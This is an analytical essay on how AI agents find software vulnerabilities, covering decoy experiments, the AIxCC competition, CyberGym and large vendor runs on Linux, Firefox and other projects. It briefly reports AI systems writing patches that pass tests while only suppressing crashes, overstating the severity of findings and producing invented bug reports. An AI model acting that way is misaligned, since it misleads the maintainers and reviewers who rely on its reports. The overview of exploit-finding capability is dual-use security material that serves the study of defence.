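
Zhang and colleagues added decoys to code to influence which hypotheses an agent checks. Each decoy was modelled on a real CVE and looked like a path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, but no input could reach that operation. They intended this as a defence against attackers' agents, but it also works as an experiment on how agents choose their hypotheses, which counting steps doesn't explain.

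The researchers tested five open-weight models on 70 test cases from 33 projects, with five decoys in each. They ran the models with and without the decoys, for up to three hours and 300 rounds per run. They counted distinct crashes in the original code that they could reproduce afterwards.

The decoys reduced real discoveries by between 38.7% (GLM-5.3) and 60.4% (Qwen3.8-Flash). Between 30.6% and 51.5% of the text that the models generated came from steps involving decoys. An agent that divided its effort evenly across the source code would have spent about 12% of it on decoys, which made the code 13.8% larger on average. The models that spent more effort on decoys also lost more real discoveries.

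Zhang and colleagues then warned Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys. Decoys still reduced the number of real bugs it found by 37.2%, compared with 60.4% without the warning. But the warning also reduced discoveries in code that had no decoys, perhaps because the agent dismissed some real bugs as decoys.

So resemblance to known vulnerabilities strongly affects which hypotheses an agent checks. This is better evidence for pattern matching than a count of steps, because the researchers added the resemblance themselves and the agents' behaviour changed. The pattern was fairly abstract, since the decoys ran through several functions and used each project's own naming style.

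The experiment is weaker evidence about program understanding, because the researchers deliberately made it hard to prove from the source that a decoy was harmless. A careful human expert might have lost time on the decoys too. The researchers also ran each setting only once, and they left out Claude and GPT models because those models refused the task on safety grounds.

One control complicates the explanation that decoys simply use up an agent's budget. Zhang and colleagues inserted harmless code that didn't resemble a vulnerability. The agents used more tokens on it than on either of two weakened decoys, yet it reduced real discoveries the least. The researchers suggest that the agents merely read this code, which interferes little with checking real candidates. The study's measure may also have overstated the effort spent on it, because a step counted whenever a tool's output contained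 a name from the inserted code, even if the agent was examining something else in the same file.

In the trajectories, agents also return to leads they have already dismissed. In one run on OpenSC, the smart-card software, the agent noticed some odd files at step 10 and guessed that the benchmark's creator had planted bugs in them. At step 15 it decided to ignore them. At step 157 it examined them again and judged them safe. It wondered at step 204 whether they were the intended targets, dismissed them again at step 205, and at step 206 searched for a function that one of them called. The run ended after 300 steps with one confirmed crash, in OpenSC's original code. Perhaps the agent kept returning to the files because it had never proved that they were harmless.

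### What agents lose without tests

Another way to study the loop is to remove part of it and count the bugs again. He, Fox and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-RedTeam* with a system of cooperating agents built at Google and Michigan State University, and concluded that feedback from running code was critical to its performance. But some of the tasks required a working attack, and agents unsurprisingly do worse on those when they can't try one out.

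*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) tested a system with and without some of its parts on 40 vulnerabilities from the final of a US government competition. The complete system found 36, including 9 of the 12 that the researchers classed as hard. Without the part that runs the model's own test inputs and varies the failed ones, it found 19, none of them hard. With that part restored but without the tools that show which code a test reached, it found 28, only one of them hard.

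Knowing why a test failed seems to matter most for hard bugs. One of them involved leap seconds, the extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to a minute. The program had a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59, and a leap second is number 60, so looking it up reads past the end of the table. The agent's early tests didn't crash the program, which could have meant that its hypothesis was wrong. But a trace showed that the tests never reached the vulnerable function, so the hypothesis was still untested. The program's date check rejected most leap seconds but accepted certain historical ones, so the agent tried those until one worked.

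Removing the review stage reduced the total to 30, as the system ran out of time testing poor suspicions. The stage had used careful reading to cut roughly 1,030 distinct suspicions to 96 before testing.

Access to the rest of the code can also help when reviewing alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) examined 256 false alarms that a model without tools had accepted but an agent correctly rejected after inspecting the project. Because the agent was right in all of these cases, they show how the extra reading can help, but not how often it makes the verdict worse.

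*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compares several methods on ten C and C++ projects. In the full system, SAILOR, static analysis picks out suspicious lines, and GPT-5 writes a small test program around each one. Symbolic execution then treats the test program's inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would cause an error. A final stage tries those values on the project's real code with a sanitizer.

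| Method | Model | Bugs reported | Bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each source file | GPT-5 | 1,781 | 5 |
| Read each file with static analysis warnings | GPT-5 | 1,363 | 2 |
| Agent with a command line and compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 430 | 12 |
| SAILOR without static analysis | GPT-5 | 276 | 31 |
| SAILOR | GPT-5 | 1,345 | 379 |

These figures understate how well the reading methods find bugs. A report counted as confirmed only if the input it proposed crashed the real code, so a model that described a flaw correctly but got the input wrong received no credit. SAILOR's test programs can also call a project's internal functions directly. When they do, a crash shows that the function mishandles certain values, but not that an attacker could get those values to it.

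Still, SAILOR's results show that a system's discoveries can't always be credited to the model alone. Static analysis chose where to look, and symbolic execution found the input values. GPT-5 mainly had to understand enough of the surrounding code to build the test. When it failed to do that, as with OpenSSL, the system confirmed no bugs, while the agent that searched freely confirmed five there.

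Models don't always need to run code to find a vulnerability. o3 found the flaw in the Linux file server just by reading the code, but someone still had to sort its good reports from the bad ones.

### Three models and three lists of bugs

If the bugs an agent finds depend on which hypotheses it happens to try, different runs should find different bugs. In November 2026 the security company Echo tested Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, using the same scaffold. According to Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), the models produced 446 raw findings, and 121 distinct ones remained after filtering. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

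Echo concludes that relying on a single model is risky, which suits its business because it sells a product that runs several. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that each model ran only once per project. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between models is due to chance.

Chance could explain all of it. Suppose that we run one model three times, and each run has a 16% chance of finding any given bug:

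- Exactly one run finds it: 3 × 0.16 × 0.84² ≈ 33.9%
- Exactly two runs find it: 3 × 0.16² × 0.84 ≈ 6.5%
- All three runs find it: 0.16³ ≈ 0.4%

Among 121 bugs found at least once, we would expect about 101 to be found in only one run, 19 in two and 1 in all three. These numbers assume no difference between models, and they almost exactly match Echo's result. Some bugs are easier to find than others, so repeated runs would probably overlap more than this. But an overlap of 16% isn't implausibly low, given that o3 found Heelan's known bug in only 8 of 100 runs.

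*ToFu* (2026), which describes a fuzzer guided by a language model, includes repeated runs of the same system, which Echo's study lacks. The three runs found similar numbers of bugs (436, 428 and 427), but the individual bugs varied between runs.

Some evidence suggests that models also differ systematically. In Vidoc Security's test, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently found the OpenBSD bug and GPT-5.4 never did. Semgrep found that Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen 3.6 succeeded on opposite cases when they had to search whole files. The samples are small, but chance alone is a less convincing explanation for these results.

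Some of Echo's disagreement may also come from false findings, since different models would seldom invent the same bug. Echo had GLM-5.3, one of the models under test, write exploits for the 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. According to Smith, 13 didn't work, 11 did less damage than the model had reported, and 31 kept a High rating.

Echo looked into why GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed one flaw that Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, so its failure doesn't show whether it could have understood the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol read the code but was looking for a different kind of attack, which suggests that the hypothesis a model has in mind affects what it notices. Missing a bug in a large search is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't have found it.

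### Whether agents search like attackers

The agents' loop resembles the one Votipka and colleagues observed in human experts, but experts seem to be better at ruling out ideas before testing them. When Bajaj and colleagues had an agent build an exploit for a Linux bug, it had to run into an error to learn that a technique didn't fit. A trained person could have rejected the technique in advance. The agent spent two days on one obstacle before a human expert found a way round it. Building an exploit is a different task from finding a bug, but Qwen's many abandoned checks may reflect a similar weakness.

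"Attacker-style" is a fair description if it just means assuming that someone hostile controls the input and following where that input goes. Carlini et al. start from this assumption when they rank files. The system from He et al. also requires every hypothesis to include the source of the input, the dangerous operation it reaches and the conditions that make an attack possible. A second agent then criticises the evidence and can send the hypothesis back.

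Most of these searches are for faults, usually reachable ones, and don't require an agent to model an adversary in the fuller sense of asking what an attacker wants, which route would be easiest and what a successful attack would gain. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent succeeded if it crashed a test program, whether or not an attacker would have a reason to. SAILOR required even less, since its crashes didn't have to be within an attacker's reach.

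Severity ratings roughly test the fuller sense, because they depend on what an attacker could gain. GLM-5.3 rated one of Echo's findings Critical and Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it Low after its own validation. The security company XBOW similarly found that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

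Carlini and colleagues report much better results. Expert contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But the contractors were reviewing the model's own reports, which may have influenced them, and the team had already filtered the reports. The model can evidently judge severity well in many cases, though it may do so by comparing a bug with the published ratings of similar ones rather than by imagining what an attacker would do.

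Logic bugs would be a better test, because the agent has to work out what the program forbids and how someone might do it anyway. The trajectories that Zhang and colleagues studied contain little evidence about this kind of reasoning, since a crash was the only result that counted.

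## Competitions and large-scale runs

An agent's log can show how it found one bug, but not how often that approach works. Totals over many bugs can help estimate that, especially if somebody knows which bugs the software contained. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition in which the organisers planted most of the bugs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published totals from much larger runs on real software, where nobody knows how many bugs remain.

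### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help during the contest, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took part. The seven best teams in the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final a year later (DARPA, 2024). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

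The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored projects contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old bugs, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. In 16 projects, the systems had to search the whole codebase. In the other 32, they received a recent change to the code and had to find any flaw connected with it.

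Every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that pass an input to some part of the software so that a fuzzer can test it. A system proved a vulnerability by supplying an input that made the software crash or misbehave through one of these harnesses. A suspicion by itself earned no points, a proof earned up to 2, and a working repair earned up to 6, with deductions for slow or inaccurate submissions.

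DARPA reports that the teams together found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities, up from 37% in the semifinal. The organisers' slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 54 of 70, or 77%. The two figures agree if the higher one excludes seven bugs in projects that didn't count towards the score, because 54 of 63 is 86%.

The teams also found real bugs that nobody had planted. ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-organised the contest, reports 18 in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, including 12 in Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 in their later analysis.

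DARPA's average cost of about $152 was per task, not per bug. A task could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on a security alert or a bundle linking these, and several teams could succeed with the same bug. The slides put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct bugs (54 planted and 18 real), including the cost of repairs.

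### How the teams divided the work

The finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes.

The winner, Team Atlanta, combined as many independent techniques as it could. Its models and fuzzers exchanged inputs. When a model flagged a possible bug, it wrote a short Python script to generate an input that might trigger it. If the input didn't cause a crash, the fuzzers could still vary it to produce new inputs. Models also wrote descriptions of file formats so the fuzzers would produce well-formed files.

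Trail of Bits came second with a system called Buttercup, which used models only where older tools fell short. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed a cheaper model is good enough once the problem is split into small steps. Theori came third and relied much more on models. Its agents proposed candidate bugs, filtered them and then tried to trigger those that remained.

These are the points that five of the seven systems earned for proving vulnerabilities:

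| Team | Main way of finding bugs | C | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many kinds of fuzzing, plus models that propose bugs and write inputs | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing, with models writing some starting inputs | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzing and static analysis, with models in selected steps | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | Agents that propose, filter and test candidate bugs | 22.7 | 31.6 |
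| Fuzzing Brain | Basic fuzzing, plus many separate model-driven strategies | 22.6 | 29.7 |

Systems built around fuzzing did well on C, and the two that relied most on models did best on Java. But the C scores don't measure ability well, because the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the contest. This affected the Java scores less, because nearly all the Java bugs came early, when most systems were still running. However, Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project, which had seven of the 23 bugs.

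The final ranking therefore depended heavily on reliability. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta also stresses how reliable systems had to be in the contest.

Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* reports that Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or $181 per point. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model budget, which comes to roughly $103,000, or $263 per point.

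### What a fuzzer could have found alone

Researchers usually can't tell from the contest's records which part of a system found a bug, because the teams uploaded incomplete logs and an input might have passed back and forth between a model and a fuzzer before it caused a crash. Zhang, Park and colleagues instead ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same bugs afterwards. They ran it three times, for up to six hours each, with 16 processor cores for each harness that could reach a planted bug.

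| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fuzzer found it | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competing systems found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |

So more than half of the planted bugs could be found without understanding the program, at least after someone had picked the right harness. The organisers had intended some of these bugs to test repairs rather than discovery. The experiment took 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars at ordinary cloud prices.

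Zhang, Park and colleagues credit the other 22 bugs largely to language models. Nearly every team ran a fuzzer like theirs, and only a few improved it in ways that didn't involve models. Fuzzing Brain used only basic fuzzing and models, yet it found several bugs that the fuzzer missed. This is good indirect evidence, but it compares the combined results of seven systems with those of one fuzzer, and a longer fuzzing run might have found a few more bugs.

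Many of these 22 bugs were hard to reach. Some required a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, and others lay behind a step that decompressed the input or decoded special characters in it. Random changes to such an input usually break the format, so the program rejects it before the flawed code runs. A model can read the code that checks the input, or recall how the format works, and write a script that produces a valid file. This is hypothesis-and-test search in which the model uses its understanding of the program mainly to build the test, as with the image library CGIF.

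The contest was a weaker test of the ability to search a large codebase. Of the 22 bugs, 15 were in projects where the systems received a recent code change, and the changes with planted bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long. At least two of the 22 were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. A system could have suspected those from the text alone, although it still had to satisfy the conditions that guarded them.

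In a project called shadowsocks, the same overflow occurred at five places in one long function. Three systems used pattern matching to fix every copy, including those they had never triggered.

The repairs also give some idea of how well models understood the bugs. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a crashing input for each planted bug and asked for a fix. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but reviewers found 20 of them wrong. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting the number of times a loop could run instead of correcting the mistake that made it endless. A model can also trigger a crash, which confirms that a bug exists, without knowing what the bug is.

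### Reproducing a known bug

CyberGym, a benchmark that AI companies often cite, consists of real vulnerabilities that developers have fixed. In its main task, an agent gets a written description of a vulnerability and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability.

CyberGym gives the agent a hypothesis and measures how well the agent can test it. If `greet` were in the benchmark, the agent might be told that a long name overflows a buffer in the greeting code. It would still need to work out how a message reaches `greet`, whether the parser limits the name's length, and what a message with a long enough name looks like, but it would not need to pick that code out of thousands of functions or suspect the copy.

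Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 later scored 81.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained further for security work, scored 85.6%.

A model with a high score wouldn't necessarily find four-fifths of the bugs in a program it searched without help. The FreeBSD tests showed how much results on the two tasks can differ. Scores may also reflect memorized public fixes or crashing inputs for known bugs, although Anthropic took steps to limit this. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks they were using.

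CyberGym gives credit only for an input that triggers the vulnerability, which detectors never had to produce. An agent therefore can't score by labelling everything vulnerable.

### Three models on 7,000 entry points

Anthropic regularly runs the test that best isolates the effect of the model. It covers about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, the continuous fuzzing service. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside input enters the code. Each model gets one run per entry point to cause the worst crash it can. Carlini and colleagues grade the crashes from tier 1, an ordinary crash, to tier 5, where the attacker controls what the program does next.

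| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 in total | A handful across tiers 3 and 4 | | 10 |

If the older models' tier 1 and tier 2 counts don't overlap, each model caused about 250 to 275 crashes, and Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many. If the tier 1 count includes the tier 2 crashes, Mythos Preview caused between three and four times as many.

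Either way, the improvement is much more striking at the top of the scale. Mythos Preview took control of a program ten times, which the older models never did. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Turning a crash into control of a program takes planning and many rounds of testing, so these results suggest that the model got better at hypothesis-and-test search once it had a flaw to work with. They are weaker evidence that it got much better at noticing flaws.

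Every model had the same projects and the same number of runs, so a change of target can't explain the difference. But a model that works longer before giving up uses more computing in each run and gets more chances to find a crash. Carlini and colleagues would count that persistence as part of the improvement, since they list autonomy among the causes.

All three models also failed to cause a crash at more than nine in ten entry points. Many of those entry points may have no reachable bug, because these projects have already been fuzzed for years.

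### The claim that nobody trained for it

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, which they describe as a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

If this is right, the reasoning may come partly from ordinary debugging, in which a programmer also traces values, guesses at causes and runs the program to check. A model that gets better at debugging should then get better at finding vulnerabilities, even if it has not studied more of them. That would be evidence that models find vulnerabilities by understanding the program and by forming and testing hypotheses about it.

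However, the word "explicitly" limits the statement to what the developers aimed for, which may differ from what the model learned. The public text and code that companies train their models on include vulnerability reports, security patches and detailed accounts of how researchers found particular bugs. A model can learn from these without anyone intending it to become a security specialist. General improvements could also include a better memory for types of bug, or a better ability to recognise them in unfamiliar code, and both are pattern matching.

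The most direct test would be to train two models in the same way but remove security material from the training data of one, then run both on the 7,000 entry points. If they caused similar numbers of crashes, knowledge of past vulnerabilities would matter little. Only a few companies could afford this test. Removing all the security material would also be hard, because developers often fix a vulnerability without saying so, and the fix looks like any other correction.

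An easier test would be to check whether ordinary programming ability predicts the ability to find vulnerabilities across many models from different developers. There is a little evidence of this kind. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, a general model, comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other, which could be because the skill comes with general progress or because both trained their models on similar security exercises.

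OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, is a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra with extra security training. In a new test that involved finding flaws in web applications without seeing the source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 and its security version were less than four points apart.

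In both comparisons, the general model could already do most of what the specialised one could, though the extra training helped. This supports a weaker version of Anthropic's claim, that a model doesn't need a separate stage of security training to be good at this. It can't support the stronger version, because the general models may have had some security training too. OpenAI says it is investing in strengthening its models for defensive security tasks.

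### OpenAI's Linux run

In the largest published run so far, in mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in about 30 hours. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how "scout" and "analyst" agents work together to identify security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user's program can reach, then look for candidate flaws there. Other agents try to reproduce each candidate in an isolated copy of the system, test what an attacker could do with it and write a patch. Human researchers review the results before anything goes to the kernel's developers.

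The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives the number that survived each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced by running the kernel | 1,724 | 75% |
| Shown to give an ordinary user full control | 948 | 41% |

The agents also showed that 291 vulnerabilities leaked information. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $700 for each reproduced vulnerability and $1,280 for each one that gave full control.

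The agents could reproduce three out of four candidates. When Armillotta and colleagues had models judge functions one at a time, well under 1% of the alarms matched a known flaw. The rates differ partly because that study counted more strictly and looked for a harder type of bug. The scouts and analysts may also have rejected many weak ideas before anything counted as a candidate. But a pattern matcher that flagged every unchecked copy could hardly reach 75%, so the agents had evidently done a good deal of checking before they put a candidate forward.

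*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of these flaws were being publicly discussed. If those discussions came before the run, about 630 of the 948 would be zero-days, and the agents could have found the rest with the help of something they had read. Even 630 is a very large number for one run on a heavily reviewed program.

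With the same system, GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, produced 166, according to OpenAI's announcement as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). This large difference between models qualifies AISLE's argument that the capability lies mainly in the system.

It is harder to tell which difference between the models mattered, because GPT-6 Cyber is both newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and specialised for security. Running GPT-6 Astra in the same system would separate the effect of general progress from that of the extra training. The comparison also counts exploits, so a model could score lower either by finding fewer flaws or by failing to exploit the ones it found.

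OpenAI's earlier work on the kernel is even less comparable. *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reports 24 exploits that gave full control, all by GPT-5.5-Cyber, but both the model and the system had changed by October.

Another result suggests that newer models find flaws that older ones miss. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity, even though earlier AI models had already searched the browser. However, some of these flaws may be in code that Mozilla added after those searches, and the older models might have found others if they had run for longer.

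### What maintainers received

A wrong report can take the volunteers who maintain open-source projects as much time as a right one. The developers of curl, the download tool, were among the first to complain. In 2024 and 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, repeatedly described security reports that people had generated with chatbots and submitted without checking. The reports were fluent and detailed, but the flaws didn't exist, and someone had to read the code each time to find that out.

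In the autumn of 2025, curl also began to receive useful reports. A researcher who used AI-based analysis tools sent the project a long list of suspected mistakes, which led to dozens of fixes. The bad reports kept coming, and to discourage them, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities in early 2026.

Better models explain part of this change, but good and bad reports arrived in the same months from people with access to much the same models, so the senders mattered too. Someone hoping for a reward could paste a function into a chatbot and forward the answer without checking it. The useful reports came from people who had tools that examined the whole project and who understood the results well enough to discard the bad ones.

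OpenAI says that even its best models produce many false positives. In the Patch the Planet programme, which includes curl, engineers from Trail of Bits therefore check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, compare it with the project's documented guarantees, remove duplicates and correct the severity. The accuracy of the reports that maintainers receive thus reflects both the model's output and the engineers' review.

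The programme's total also came from many different methods. In an initial five-day sprint, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and identified hundreds of issues. One system did variant analysis on a large scale, extracting the patterns behind old CVEs and searching other code for similar flaws. The engineers found the models especially good at this. In other work, models wrote code to run several implementations of the same protocol side by side, so that any difference in behaviour would point to a possible bug. They also turned written specifications into tests of a program's intended behaviour, and built a fuzzing setup in less than a day that would normally take weeks.

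The first method begins with pattern matching. The specification tests require some understanding of a program's purpose. In the fuzzing setup, the fuzzer finds the bugs and the model does ordinary programming. OpenAI doesn't break down the hundreds of issues by method, so it's unclear which kind of reasoning was most productive.

Even accurate reports add to the workload. Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Hacker News.

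### Spending, filters and missing baselines

More spending can raise a total without any change in reasoning. Suppose that a run has a 1% chance of finding a particular bug. The chance that at least one run finds it is:

- with 10 runs: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- with 100 runs: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A company that pays for ten times as many runs will report far more bugs from the same model. Comparisons like the one on 7,000 entry points mostly avoid this problem, but comparing OpenAI's Linux run with Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD would not, because one cost about sixty times as much as the other.

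Sanitizers make the results look more precise than the reasoning behind them. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real, which they credit to the sanitizer. If an agent makes 100 guesses and a sanitizer confirms one, the agent's precision is 1%, but the precision of its reports is 100%. Perfect precision in the reports could come from very good reasoning or from low-effort guessing on a large scale. The number of rejected guesses would help distinguish the two, but companies rarely publish it.

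The filter also favours memory errors over logic bugs, so large runs provide the most evidence about memory errors, for which a model can guess and rely on the filter to reject wrong answers.

Researchers usually can't tell which bugs a search missed, but the AI Cyber Challenge used planted bugs, so Zhang, Park and colleagues could count the seven that everyone missed and examine why. Two of them required inputs that had gone through encryption or similar calculations, which the models tried to do themselves and got wrong. Nobody can count the bugs that OpenAI's run missed, because the total number of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel is unknown. The agents found most of the vulnerabilities within reach of these methods if there are 2,000, but fewer than one in ten if there are 20,000.

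Success on a task also doesn't show whether the agent used its evidence faithfully or how much time and money it took, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 studies. They add that differences in targets, tools and measures make the results hard to compare.

None of these runs gave human experts the same budget. At $150 an hour, $1.2 million would pay for about 8,000 hours, or four people for a year. Four good kernel specialists probably wouldn't produce 948 working exploits in that time, but they might find subtler flaws, and might do much better if some of the money went to fuzzing. DARPA compares its $152 per task with bug bounties, which companies pay for bug reports and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty reflects what a bug is worth to the company, so it is a poor estimate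 of what a person would need to spend to find one.
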